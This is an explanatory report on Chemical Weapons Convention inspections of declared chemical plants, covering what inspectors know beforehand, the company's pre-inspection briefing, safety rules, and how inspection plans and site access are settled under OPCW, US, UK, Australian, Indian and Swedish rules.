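# Pre-inspection briefings and inspection plans at chemical plants declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention

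## Who inspects chemical plants, and what inspectors know before they arrive

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), a treaty in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It also opens civilian chemical plants to international inspectors, because many chemicals that industry needs every day can serve as weapons or as ingredients for them. Each visit to a plant begins with a pre-inspection briefing, in which company staff present the site, its operations and its safety rules. The inspectors then propose an inspection plan, which lists the areas they want to see and the order, and agree on it with the company and officials of the host country.

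The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, sends the inspectors. It had 193 member states at the end of 2024 (OPCW, 2025). The four non-members are Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan, according to *The OPCW’s never-ending fight to eliminate chemical weapons*, an article in the chemistry magazine C&EN. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile of chemical weapons in July 2023, and most inspections now take place at industrial sites (200 of 229 in 2024). These industrial inspections are routine. A member state that suspects another of cheating can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site, declared or not, but no state has ever done so.

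### Three schedules and a fourth class

The treaty sorts the chemicals that matter most into three lists, called schedules, roughly by how much legitimate use they have.

Schedule 1 lists warfare agents, such as the nerve agent sarin and the blister agent sulfur mustard. States may allow these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, so they have no use in everyday products. Schedule 2 covers toxic chemicals and precursors (ingredients for making warfare agents) that have small-scale commercial uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a precursor of sulfur mustard and a common solvent in inks. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War weapon that manufacturers now use to make plastics.

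The fourth class, "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs), consists of sites that make organic chemicals not listed on any of the schedules. The treaty's term for these products is "discrete organic chemicals", which covers nearly every carbon compound with a definite identity, including the active ingredient of aspirin. *Inspection Information for Producers and Users of Chemicals*, from the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office, explains that the concern is the equipment, which could also make toxic chemicals or their precursors. The OPCW's selection method favours sites whose products contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, because many warfare agents contain one of these elements.

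A site can be inspected once its output passes a threshold. The table gives the thresholds, the OPCW's 2024 inspections, and the average number of inspector-days per inspection.

| Class | Everyday product | Threshold for inspection, per year | Inspections in 2024 | Inspector-days per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | None | Any declared facility | 11 | 20.8 |
| Schedule 2 | Ink | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical | 42 | 18.0 |
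| Schedule 3 | Plastics | 200 tonnes | 10 | 9.8 |
| OCPF | Aspirin | 200 tonnes | 137 | 8.3 |

The most common kind of inspection is also the lightest, and any one company rarely receives one. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), which the British government must submit to Parliament each year, records 66 organisations that declared organic-chemical production in 2025 and three inspections at sites of that kind. At that rate, most of these organisations will give a briefing once in many years, if ever.

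### What the inspectors have to establish

Every government sends the OPCW a yearly declaration about its relevant plant sites, and inspectors check sites against it. The treaty's Verification Annex sets out the aims and procedures of inspections. In OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the official edition of the text, the general aim at all three classes of commercial site is to verify that activities are consistent with the declaration. Inspectors must also verify that no Schedule 1 chemical is present and, above all, that nobody is producing one there. At Schedule 2 sites, they must also verify "non-diversion", which means that none of the declared chemical has gone to a prohibited use.

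The first and second aims require different work. A team can check a declared production figure by reading the production records, but to verify an absence it has to choose where to look. The treaty defines a plant as a relatively self-contained production area, and a plant site as one or more plants under one operational control, together with shared facilities such as laboratories, warehouses and waste treatment. Inspections focus on the declared plants, but a laboratory or disused building elsewhere on the site can matter for the second aim, and a team with a day can't search everything.

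Before each inspection, the OPCW's Director-General issues an inspection mandate, written instructions that set the inspection's aims and limits. The team must follow it strictly.

### Who is on site, and what they want

The inspection team usually has two to four members, or up to six when it will take chemical samples. They are full-time OPCW staff with technical training, and the host government has accepted each of them in advance. They want to complete the mandate in the time allowed, and the treaty requires them to disturb the plant as little as possible.

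Officials from the national authority, the government office that applies the treaty in a country, accompany the inspectors as an escort team (called the Host Team in the United States). In Britain, the UK National Authority (UKNA) usually sends two officials and a technical adviser from the government's defence laboratory at Porton Down. UKNA's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide for firms that expect an inspection, gives the escorts four objectives: to ensure that the inspectors' legitimate requirements are fully met, disruption to the plant is minimal, confidential company information stays safe, and the inspectors remain within the bounds of the treaty.

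Only the first of these directly serves the inspectors' purpose; the others protect the company or hold the inspectors to their limits. The department that houses UKNA also describes its objective as demonstrating the UK's compliance, which is a reasonable aim for a government but not a neutral one. The Australian office calls its escorts an intermediary between the inspectors and the site, but also says that the escorts and the company together make up the "Inspected State Party", the treaty's name for the side under inspection. The escorts and the company therefore share an interest in a clean result.

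Company staff give the briefing, guide inspectors round the site, produce the records and answer questions. They presumably want a short visit that doesn't interrupt production or expose trade secrets, and a report without open questions. To protect trade secrets, the treaty provides "managed access", a right to shield sensitive items while showing compliance by other means. In Britain, a company that keeps inadequate records or denies inspectors sufficient access also risks prosecution.

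### One visit, from notice to findings

The sequence is much the same everywhere, because the treaty fixes most of it.

| Step | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The OPCW names the site to the national authority, which alerts the company | At least 48 hours before arrival on site for Schedule 2; at least 120 hours for Schedule 3 and OCPF |
| Arrival | Escorts meet the team, usually at an airport, and check its equipment | The team must be able to reach the site within 12 hours |
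| Mandate | The team hands over the Director-General's instructions, and the escorts check them before leaving for the site | None |
| Briefing | Company staff present the site | Three hours at most |
| Plan | The team proposes areas, order and timings, and the parties agree them | None |
| Inspection | The team visits plants, reads records and questions staff | 96 hours for Schedule 2; 24 hours for Schedule 3 and OCPF |
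| Preliminary findings | The team presents its written findings, and both sides sign | Within 24 hours of the end of the inspection |

The team and the host government can agree to extend the inspection beyond 24 hours. Inspectors could insist on working round the clock, but in practice they keep roughly to the site's normal hours, so the 24 hours are spread over more than one day. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office tells companies to expect a team at a Schedule 3 or OCPF site for two to three working days, including time to write its preliminary findings. A final report follows within ten days.

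### What the inspectors do not know

Before the briefing, the inspectors' main official source on a plant is its declaration. For an OCPF site, Part IX of the Verification Annex, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* reproduces, asks for this much:

- the name of the plant site and of the owner or operating company;
- its precise location and address;
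- its main activities;
- the approximate number of plants that make the relevant organic chemicals;
- the approximate total output for the previous year, in one of three ranges: under 1,000 tonnes, 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, or above 10,000 tonnes;
- for products with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, the number of plants that make them and the output of each, again in ranges.

The government declares a site's production only as a wide range, and a site that made 1,100 tonnes last year falls in the same one as a site that made 9,900 tonnes. The government does not have to name any chemicals, describe a process or a reactor, supply a map, or mention the other buildings on the site.

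Declarations for the scheduled chemicals go further. For a Schedule 2 site, the government must name each chemical above the threshold, give the quantities and purposes, identify the plant down to the building number, and state its production capacity and whether it is dedicated to that chemical or multi-purpose. Schedule 3 declarations fall in between, naming the chemicals but giving output in ranges. Neither has to include a site plan or an account of the process, although a state that declares a chemical weapons store must provide a detailed site diagram with a boundary map.

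UKNA warns companies that the inspection team "has little, if any, knowledge" of the site and its manufacturing processes before the visit, because nobody declares that information to the OPCW. The Australian office tells operators that the declared information "provides little detail about activities taking place at the facility". Both offices advise companies to prepare a thorough briefing.

Both guides are undated and contain old material. UKNA's names a department that the British government created in 2023, so its current text dates from then or later. But its average of ten inspections a year seems to come from an earlier edition, since the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero lists 28 for the five years from 2021 to 2025. The Australian guide says the OPCW has not yet begun chemical sampling at OCPF sites, but inspectors did so at one British site in 2025. The guides' age hardly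 matters for the information gap, because the amendments listed at the front of the OPCW edition do not change the contents of industry declarations. Inspectors therefore learn about as little from declarations now as they did in 1997.

Inspectors know more about some sites than others before they arrive. The OPCW inspects a Schedule 2 site soon after its first declaration and periodically after that, every three to four years on average in Britain, so it will often have an earlier report. For an OCPF site, there may be no earlier report. Inspectors can presumably also read a company's website and brochures, though the company writes these itself.

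The other two parties have had time to prepare. An OCPF operator gets at least five days' notice. UKNA makes preliminary visits to newly declared Schedule 2 sites and to Schedule 3 sites above the inspection threshold, and it will visit an OCPF site on request after the notice arrives. Australian officials also visit the site beforehand and advise the company on its briefing. By the time the briefing starts, the escorts may already have toured the plant and discussed the presentation with the people giving it. This is legitimate and probably makes briefings clearer, but it means that the inspectors are the only people in the room hearing about the site for the first time.

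It is hard for outsiders to judge how well this works in practice because inspection reports are confidential. Under the treaty, the OPCW can release general information about its work, but it normally needs the consent of the state concerned to release details of an inspection. Inspectors sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave the OPCW. The published information is mostly totals. The British report on 2025 mentions five inspections, three of them at organic-chemical sites, and adds that the OPCW acknowledged first-class cooperation at every site and that no issue remained unresolved. It does not name the three companies or describe what happened at any of them.

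Even the confidential reports may hold little about the briefing itself. UKNA prints the OPCW's template for preliminary findings at an OCPF site. On it, the team marks whether the company briefed it as the treaty requires and whether there was a site tour, and enters the times the briefing began and ended. The template has no heading for what the company told the inspectors. The briefing slides might show this, but in Australia the company decides whether they may leave the site, and British escorts check before departure that the team's computer drives are blank. The public evidence on briefings therefore consists largely of rules, official guides and blank forms, and most of the guides come from the governments whose plants the inspectors visit.

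## What the company must tell inspectors in the briefing

Paragraph 37 of Part II of the treaty's Verification Annex, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires facility representatives to brief inspectors after they reach the site and before the inspection starts. The briefing must cover the facility, the activities there, safety measures, and the administrative and logistic arrangements for the inspection, using maps and other documentation as appropriate. It must be as short as possible and last no more than three hours.

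Paragraph 37 leaves a lot open. *Pre-inspection Briefing Guidelines*, from Sweden's national authority, the Inspectorate of Strategic Products (ISP), offers companies some help. It interprets "facility representatives" as company staff, not government officials, and notes that the treaty does not define "other documentation". Paragraph 37 also sets no standard of detail. On a literal reading, a company could satisfy it with a site map, a sentence on its main products, the evacuation procedure and where to find the canteen. Most of what inspectors hear therefore depends on national rules and OPCW recommendations.

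### The three-hour limit

The treaty gives no reason for the three-hour limit, and the Swedish, Indian and American guides repeat it without explanation. It presumably dates from the negotiations in Geneva, which ended in 1992. During the talks, governments held trial inspections at plants in their own countries and reported the results. The Conference on Disarmament, which hosted the talks, recorded an Iranian paper titled "National Trial Inspection" in August 1990 and received Australia's report on a trial at a "Schedule 3/other relevant facility" in February 1992. The Australian site was close to the kind of commercial site that OPCW teams mostly visit today. Such trials would have shown how long it takes to explain a plant to outsiders, but it is unclear whether the three-hour limit came from one of them.

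The time limit on the briefing seems meant to stop the host from wasting the inspectors' time, as the neighbouring rules do. The host has 12 hours to get the team to the site, and escorts must not delay the inspectors. Briefing time does not count towards the inspection, according to the *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook* from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that hosts OPCW teams. Without a limit, a host could keep inspectors in a meeting room for a day while staff tidied up elsewhere, and the 24 hours allowed for the inspection would not have started. This matters little at an OCPF site, where the company has had at least five days to tidy up anyway. But the general rules in Part II cover all kinds of inspection, including those at weapons facilities, where notice can be as short as 24 hours and an extra day would matter more.

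A short briefing also suits companies because it gives staff less time to reveal trade secrets by accident. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, found that losing trade secrets was the chemical industry's main worry about inspections, and it listed limits on an inspection's duration among the protections.

The three-hour limit is probably a problem only occasionally. ISP tells companies that "one hour is usually sufficient". An hour may be too short where the two sides don't share a language, because a presenter who has to stop for interpretation after every sentence covers about half as much. The specimen notification in India's National Authority CWC's *Chemical Industry Inspections*, a training manual for escort officers, includes a request for two technically qualified interpreters. Indian companies must also fit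 the site tour into the three hours, according to the same authority's *Verification*, a summary of the inspection process, whereas American companies give the tour after the inspection period has started.

### Required and optional topics in the United States

American law is more specific than the treaty. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Scope and conduct of inspections* (15 CFR 716.4, 2013) requires a company to cover nine topics and allows others, six of which it names.

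| The company must address | The company may also address |
|---|---|
| Health and safety requirements, and alarms | Key personnel |
| Declared activities, business and manufacturing operations | Management, organisation and history |
| Physical layout | Concerns about confidential business information |
| The limits of the declared facility | Types and location of records |
| Scheduled chemicals on site, declared and undeclared | A draft facility agreement, if there is one |
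| A block flow diagram or simplified process diagram | A proposed inspection plan |
| Plants and units used for the declared operations | |
| Administrative and logistic information | |
| Updates or revisions to the declared data | |

The required list adds a process diagram and a list of "undeclared" scheduled chemicals, both of which are useful to inspectors and missing from paragraph 37. "Undeclared" normally means that the amounts are too small for the company to have to declare. A team that has to establish the absence of Schedule 1 chemicals would want to know about any scheduled chemical on the premises, whatever the quantity. The regulation doesn't require companies to say where they keep their records, though that is probably the most useful practical information for a team with only a day.

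The last required topic in the table, updates to declared data, may actually be optional. The 2013 edition of the regulation requires a company to mention them, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Pre-inspection briefing (PIB)*, the agency's current summary for companies, lists them as optional. Either the government has amended the rule since 2013 or the summary is imprecise. If the topic is required, a company that has found a mistake in its own declaration has to raise it in the first few hours; otherwise the briefing rule, at least, would allow the company to wait and see whether the inspectors notice.

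### The OPCW's recommendations for an OCPF site

The OPCW publishes a list of recommended contents for briefings at OCPF sites. The list is not binding and is much longer than the American one. Inspectors arrive with a preliminary plan and adjust it after the briefing, so the value of each item depends on what they can do with it in the next day or two.

The list of required information starts with the names and functions of the people in the room. Under paragraph 46, inspectors may interview any member of staff, with host officials present, and they can use the list of functions to decide whom to ask. An older edition of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook* suggests introducing the person who decides on access and confidentiality, a technical contact, a records expert and the escorts. It also advises, in capital letters, against giving out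 their telephone numbers.

The company next gives general information about the site: its history, type of industry, management, certificates from outside bodies, security features, number of employees, total area, and any changes since the last inspection. Much of this is background, but some of it is useful to inspectors. They can compare the account of recent changes with the previous inspection report, if there is one. If a site employs 400 people and has declared one small plant, most of its staff must be doing something else, and inspectors can ask what. Security features can be informative too. *Lessons Learned from Industry Inspections*, which the Bureau of Industry and Security last updated in 2004 after hosting more than 40 inspections, lists armed guards, guard dogs and motion detectors among possible signs of Schedule 1 work, though with the caveat that American firms have ordinary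 reasons for many of these signs.

Some of the logistics part is trivial, such as lodging, meals and badges, but it also covers the company's policy on mobile phones and the site's working hours, which determine how many usable hours the team has. It also includes an office for the inspectors, which the OPCW wants to be lockable and available throughout the inspection. The treaty gives the team's papers the same protection as diplomatic papers, but this would mean little in practice if the team had nowhere to lock them up.

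For many teams, the layout is probably the most important part, since the declaration of an OCPF site does not include a map. The OPCW asks companies to show the declared plants and any plants for scheduled chemicals. It also asks for three kinds of place that the declaration may not have mentioned at all:

- shared facilities, such as laboratories, warehouses, waste treatment and pilot plants (small units for trying out a process);
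- plants that the company doesn't have to declare, for example because they make polymers or inorganic chemicals;
- other companies inside the same fence.

The briefing lets inspectors see how much of the site the declaration covers. Pilot plants and laboratories deserve attention because a few kilograms of a warfare agent can be made without a full production line. If the government has declared the site's coordinates, the OPCW also suggests that the company identify a point where inspectors can take a GPS reading to confirm that they are at the right place.

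The OPCW asks the company to give the types of organic chemicals as product group codes, which are broad numbered categories. The Bureau of Industry and Security tells American OCPF sites that they don't have to name their chemicals in the briefing. The company should, however, list every scheduled chemical on the site, including those below the declaration threshold, and give the quantities it has produced and any change from the declared figures. Inspectors can later compare the codes with the raw materials and finished products in the warehouse. They can also ask for the complete list of chemicals on site, which the OPCW includes among the records that inspectors generally request.

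The last part of the presentation covers each production unit: its yearly output, types of reaction, main and downstream steps (such as filtration or distillation), construction materials, controls and safety equipment, and whether it runs in batches or continuously and makes one product or several. Inspectors can use these details to work out what the equipment could make, which is the reason for inspecting OCPF sites. A continuous plant for a single product is hard to convert, whereas a multipurpose batch plant makes one load at a time, and its operators can clean it and switch to a different product the next week. Construction materials matter because a company would not normally pay for Hastelloy, an expensive corrosion-resistant alloy, unless its process were highly corrosive. Corrosive ingredients are common in the production of warfare agents, but also of medicines and pesticides,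 so the alloy is only a reason to ask questions. Inspectors would presumably want to start with a multipurpose batch plant that has Hastelloy reactors.

Companies can supply all this without giving away a recipe. The older Bureau of Industry and Security handbook recommends using a block diagram and leaving out flow rates, operating conditions and yields. An inspector can use such a diagram to follow the process on foot from raw material to product, but not to calculate the plant's production capacity.

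### What changes at a Schedule 2 site

At Schedule 2 sites, inspectors must also verify that chemicals have not been diverted to prohibited uses. The OPCW recommends the same structure for these briefings, with more information in the parts on chemicals and production.

| Subject | OCPF site | Schedule 2 site |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the chemicals | Product group codes | Specific information on each Schedule 2 chemical, including scientific and trade names |
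| Quantities | Output of each plant | Amounts produced, processed and consumed |
| Comparison with the declaration | Any changes | The declared figures, with any changes or discrepancies |
| Capacity | Not on the list | Production capacity and the method of calculating it |
| Chemistry | Types of reaction | Types of reaction, with reaction schemes or process diagrams |
| Mass balance | Not on the list | A calculation that the company should do in advance |

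In a mass balance for a chemical that a site consumes, the opening stock plus the amount received should equal the amount consumed plus the closing stock. Suppose a company began the year with 12 tonnes, received 90, consumed 85 and ended with 15. The two sides come to 102 and 100 tonnes, so the company has two tonnes to account for. The gap could have an innocent explanation, such as waste, residues in drums or badly calibrated meters, but inspectors checking for diversion can't ignore it.

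The OPCW recommends the calculation because it helps a company identify potential issues and prepare its explanations. This is sensible, since it can save inspectors from spending an afternoon on a discrepancy caused by a faulty meter. But it also means that a well-prepared company will have found the missing two tonnes before the inspectors do, and that they will probably hear about the gap and the company's explanation at the same time.

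Schedule 2 sites may also have a facility agreement, a standing arrangement between the government and the OPCW about inspections at that site. The American model agreement covers matters such as safety procedures, the site tour, access and the records the company will routinely make available. Where an agreement exists, the briefing for a repeat inspection can presumably be shorter.

### Why the records stay out of the briefing

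The OPCW says companies should leave production records out of the briefing material but have them ready when the inspection begins. The only reason it gives is that the review of records is a separate process, but there are other good reasons. A year of batch sheets would not fit into a three-hour briefing. Under paragraph 45, inspectors choose the items they inspect, but the company would choose any records shown in the briefing. Waiting also benefits the company at Schedule 3 and OCPF sites, where the two sides have to agree on the inspectors' access to records. A company that put records in its presentation would give up its say over that access before anyone had asked for it.

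Having the records ready saves inspection time. The inspectors' 24 hours start when the briefing ends, so if a clerk needs two hours to fetch log sheets from an archive across town, those two hours count against the 24.

### Safety rules

In the safety part of the briefing, the company tells the inspectors about the site's hazards, alarms, evacuation routes and assembly points, the protective equipment they need, and the distance to the nearest hospital. The inspectors need this information because they will walk through plants with flammable and toxic contents, often for the first time, and because paragraph 43 requires them to follow the site's safety regulations. Under paragraph 40, they may not operate any equipment themselves. If they think an operation is necessary for their task, they have to ask the company's representative, who must carry out the request "to the extent possible".

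Safety rules also decide where inspectors can go and what they can carry. The specimen presentation that ISP includes with its guidelines contains a full set of such rules. Inspectors must follow the directions of plant staff. They may not touch equipment, raw materials or products, or use mobile phones in the plant area. Any device that generates electricity or static must be of an explosion-proof type, unless the host approves an exception. Entry is generally forbidden in seven situations:

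- where there are "Danger" or "No Entry" signs;
- where heavy-load machines are in operation;
- where welding is in progress;
- where workers are dismantling equipment;
- where equipment is in operation;
- where construction is under way;
- inside apparatus or pits.

Most of these are standard in any factory, but the ban on areas where equipment is in operation could, read literally, cover most of a working chemical plant. If the team thinks it necessary to inspect one of these areas, the rules allow it to negotiate with its hosts. Inspectors then have to argue for access they might otherwise have had as a matter of course.

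Under paragraph 27, the host may not stop inspectors from bringing approved equipment onto the site, but paragraph 43 requires them to follow the site's rules once they are there. A team could therefore be allowed to bring an instrument to the plant but not to switch it on next to a reactor.

The OPCW's Health and Safety Policy, quoted in the manual of India's National Authority CWC, says that if a national or site rule is at least as strict as the OPCW's, the host must either provide whatever is needed to meet it or waive it. A company that requires a special respirator, for example, can't turn inspectors away for lacking one if it didn't supply it. If the OPCW's rule is stricter, the team leader may hold the inspectors to it, as long as this doesn't violate the site's own requirements.

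When the two sides can't agree on site about what a safety rule means, the team leader refers the question to the Director-General. The Director-General may authorise the team to go ahead, but the inspection can proceed only if the host government agrees, so the inspectors would have to wait outside while the dispute lasted. Under the policy, the government is still obliged by the treaty to provide access, so a government that used safety as a pretext for refusing it would be in breach.

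How far a dishonest host can exploit safety restrictions depends on whether inspectors can recognise a false hazard. The specimen mandate in the Indian manual is for a team that includes an analytical chemist and a specialist in chemical production, who would know whether a process really requires a closed area. The older Bureau of Industry and Security handbook advises companies to name the areas with restricted access and be ready to explain the restrictions to inspectors and escorts. Inspectors can also check whether a plant's precautions are consistent. If a building requires breathing apparatus because of fumes, it should have gas detectors, and its operators should be wearing the apparatus too. It would be harder to catch a company that scheduled real welding or maintenance in an inconvenient place for the day of the visit.

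The safety briefing can also help the inspectors, because the company has to describe its hazards to protect them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's list of possible signs of Schedule 1 work includes routine protective equipment, decontamination equipment, alarm systems, gas monitors and emergency shelters. A company that understated its hazards to avoid questions would put the inspectors at risk, and its own staff would probably be wearing equipment that contradicted the briefing.

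### Preparation with national officials

Companies rarely prepare the briefing alone. In India, as in Australia, officials visit the site beforehand. A team of escort officers arrives one or two days ahead, studies the plant's earlier declarations and inspection history, and helps the company prepare the presentation, although a member of the company's staff must deliver it. By June 2024 India had received 383 inspections under the treaty's industry provisions, 217 of them at OCPF sites, according to India's National Authority CWC. Its officials therefore have more experience of these briefings than the company presenters, most of whom are probably giving their first.

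American companies can ask the Host Team to come early to help with the briefing, the records, the plant's readiness for a visual inspection and the inspection plan, according to the current Bureau of Industry and Security handbook. According to the older edition, officials on these visits listened to the site's briefing, went through its diagrams, checked its coordinates, reviewed the tour route, discussed questions the inspectors might ask, and trained the site's escorts. Companies could also request a free visit of this kind before any inspection was expected.

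This preparation is in effect a rehearsal with a well-informed audience. Officials can catch a wrong figure or a missing building before it causes a misunderstanding, and inspectors get a clearer presentation. But the questions most likely to come up in the rehearsal are those that would have surprised the company, so it has answers ready when the inspectors arrive. The Bureau of Industry and Security also recommends that everyone involved in the inspection attend the briefing, so that they hear the same ground rules as the inspectors. This is good for safety and confidentiality, but it means that employees such as shift supervisors hear the company's official account before inspectors question them.

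Slide templates standardise the briefing further. The OPCW has its lists, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Pre-Inspection Briefing* is an interactive presentation with twelve headings for companies to work through. The absence of Schedule 1 chemicals comes fourth, ahead of the physical layout, so a company that followed this order would assure inspectors on the main point of their visit before describing the site. Published templates probably help inspectors on balance, because inspectors know what a full briefing contains and can ask about anything a company skips, such as the part on undeclared plants.

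### A specimen briefing

ISP's sample presentation, nine pages plus an appendix, is for a fictional company called Jordi Chemicals. The original seems to be Japanese, because the company's capital is in yen and the safety rules carry the name METI Chemical, after Japan's economy ministry. The presentation shows fairly well what an inspector at an OCPF site learns from an ordinary, cooperative briefing.

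The first pages show the locations of the plant, the airport and three hospitals, the nearest of which is five minutes away by car. The next pages contain an outline of the company, with spaces for the number of employees and the main products, an organisation chart, and a plan of the administration building with the off-limits rooms shaded. The site plan follows. It shows five plants with letter codes (PY, GS1, GS2, AA and AB) and an inorganic plant, with the declared ones shaded. It also shows a tank yard, a warehouse, a quality-control laboratory, waste-water treatment, an incinerator, and an area that belongs to another company. The plan gives dimensions of about 120 by 60 metres and includes a route for the tour.

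The last page summarises production. Five plants make organic chemicals, and three of them make products with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. One of the three makes between 30 and 200 tonnes a year, another between 200 and 1,000, and the third between 1,000 and 10,000. Inspectors learn almost nothing new from these totals, since the government has already declared the same numbers in much the same ranges. The table beside them is more useful because it has columns for the chemical name, product name and plant of each item, which lets inspectors connect products with buildings for the first time. American companies don't have to disclose this much. Since OCPF inspections focus on plants that handle those three elements, the inspectors now know which three plants to inspect first.

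After the specimen briefing, inspectors still don't know how any of the plants works. It leaves out reaction types, a process diagram, construction materials, and whether a plant runs in batches or can switch between products. ISP's guidelines, on the pages just before the specimen, suggest including all of these except the diagram. A company that copied the specimen would meet the requirements of paragraph 37 but leave out most of what an inspector needs to judge what the equipment could make. The specimen also omits a list of scheduled chemicals in small quantities, what the inorganic plant makes, and what the neighbouring company does.

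The specimen's organisation chart includes a Research Section, but its site plan shows only a quality control laboratory. The researchers may share that laboratory or work at another address, or the mismatch may be an oversight in the specimen. In a real briefing, it would be worth asking about this before leaving the room, because a research laboratory is one of the places where a small amount of a Schedule 1 chemical could be made.

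## How the site tour and the inspection plan are settled

By the end of the briefing, the inspectors have a site map, a list of hazards and some idea of which buildings matter, and they must plan the next day. On many visits, company staff first take them round the site. The team leader then proposes an inspection plan, the escorts and the company comment on it, and work begins. The plan largely determines which buildings the inspectors enter, because teams very rarely revise it once the inspection is under way, according to UKNA.

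### Where the requirement for a plan comes from

The treaty describes the plan in detail only for challenge inspections, which no state has ever requested. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, reproduces the rules from Part X of the Verification Annex. Under paragraphs 32 to 34, the host briefs the team before letting it in, gives it a map or sketch to scale that shows every structure on the site, and explains which staff and records are available. The host may also point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and irrelevant to the inspection. The team then prepares an "initial inspection plan" and makes it available to the host and the site's staff. The plan must specify the team's activities, the areas it wants to enter and whether it will split into subgroups.

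Paragraph 43 limits the briefing and the discussion of the plan to three hours in total at facilities that the state has already declared. This limit probably does not apply to OCPF sites, because Part X's definition of a declared facility covers plants for scheduled chemicals but excludes them.

The treaty has no rules on inspection plans for routine inspections. Part II, in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *General Rules of Verification*, requires a briefing but doesn't mention a plan, and Parts VII, VIII and IX, which govern the three classes of commercial site, don't mention one either. The three-hour limit therefore applies only to the briefing, and the treaty sets no time limit on discussing the plan.

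The treaty requires a plan for investigations into the alleged use of chemical weapons as well as for challenge inspections. Under Part XI, the team must prepare the plan before it starts, partly as a basis for logistic and safety arrangements, and update it as needed (*Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons*, Acts Online, a South African legislation website). Both procedures follow an accusation, and the negotiators may have thought that visits to declared plants could do without a formal plan, but the treaty gives no reason for the difference.

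At commercial sites, the inspection plan is based mainly on practice. Paragraph 42 of Part II requires OPCW staff to write detailed procedures into an inspection manual. The manual presumably covers the plan, because the OPCW's report template has a line for the plan.

In Australia, the plan is also a legal requirement. The *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994*, as Parliament passed it, requires the inspection team to give the Director of the country's Chemical Weapons Convention Office a plan after an initial briefing, with its proposed activities and the places it wants to enter. This requirement covers both routine and challenge inspections, and its wording closely follows Part X. Oddly, the Act defines the inspection team as an Australian national inspector and the people assisting that inspector, including the OPCW's inspectors. On paper, an Australian official therefore leads the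 team that has to produce the plan. This probably has more to do with search warrants, which a national inspector executes, than with how visits run.

### What goes into a plan

British companies can expect a plan that lists the areas the team wants to inspect, the proposed order and provisional timings. The team may present it in writing or orally. The order often depends on practical matters, and UKNA gives the example of a plant manager who is only available on certain days.

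Besides the declared plants and their control rooms, British companies should expect requests to see:

- pilot plants and disused plants;
- laboratories;
- warehouses and stores for raw materials and finished products;
- waste treatment facilities and maintenance workshops;
- first-aid rooms, fire stations and security offices.

UKNA tells companies that inspectors will be interested in the medicines available in the first-aid room and in the first-aiders' qualifications. A site that made nerve agents would want antidotes and trained medical staff close by.

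On a large or complicated site, the team may split in two. The number of escorts limits this, because the host has a right under paragraph 49 of Part II to observe everything the inspectors do. In Australia, where two officials usually escort a team of two or three, one official and one company employee go with each group. Paragraph 41 forbids the host to delay the team by accompanying it, so a government that sent a single escort and then refused to let the team split would find the refusal hard to justify.

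### Who decides

National guides differ on how the inspection plan is settled. In Britain, all parties discuss and agree the plan. The guide from the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office says only that the OPCW team leader presents it. That guide dates from 2014, judging by the title of the foreign ministry's web page for it, DFAT's *Inspection Information for Producers and Users of Chemicals 2014* (2014). In the United States, companies may propose a plan in their briefing, with help from the Bureau of Industry and Security, so the host may write the first draft. Paragraph 45 of Part II gives inspectors the right to unimpeded access to the site and to choose the items to be inspected.

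These accounts can be reconciled. Under paragraph 66, the rules for a specific type of inspection override the general rules in Part II where the two differ. So the inspectors' free choice under paragraph 45 applies unless a rule for Schedule 2, Schedule 3 or OCPF sites restricts it, and some of those rules require the host's agreement. In practice, timing and order also depend on the host's cooperation, because someone has to unlock the building and explain the process. UKNA's statement that all parties agree the plan probably describes a conversation in which the team names the areas it wants to see, the company explains when it can show them, and the escorts object if they think a request goes too far.

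The host has less formal say over the plan at a challenge inspection, where paragraph 46 of Part X requires the team only to consider the host's suggested changes. The Australian Act is stricter, requiring the team at a site without a facility agreement to modify its plan, in consultation with the Director, as far as is justified to protect sensitive equipment, information and places. But a later section of the Act bars officials from using their powers inconsistently with the treaty, which should prevent a Director from insisting on changes that the treaty doesn't support.

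### Different access rules for each class of site

How much the host can refuse depends on the class of site. The table compares the rules for Schedule 2 sites, Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs. The Schedule 2 rules come from *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. The Schedule 3 rules come from Part VIII, which the Federation of American Scientists hosts as *Activities Not Prohibited under this Convention in Accordance with Article VI*. The OCPF rules come from Part IX, which the Federation also hosts.

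| | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | OCPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus of the inspection | Declared Schedule 2 plants | Declared Schedule 3 plants | Plants making the relevant organic chemicals, especially those with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine |
| Special limits at those plants | Facility agreement, if there is one | None | Host may use managed access |
| Rest of the site | Host must grant access, under a facility agreement or managed access | Both sides must agree on the extent | Both sides must agree on the extent |
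| Records | Host must provide access, as appropriate | Only if both sides agree that it will help | Only if both sides agree that it will help |
| Facility agreement | Usual, unless both sides agree to do without | Only if the host asks for one | Only if the host asks for one |

In all three classes, inspectors who ask to see the rest of the site rely on paragraph 51 of Part II, which gives them the right to have ambiguities cleared up. On a strict reading, inspectors at an OCPF site can ask to see the workshop only if something is unclear, and the host must still agree on how much they see. OCPF sites are the only class where the treaty expressly lets the host manage access even to the declared plants, and they are also the class the OPCW inspects most often.

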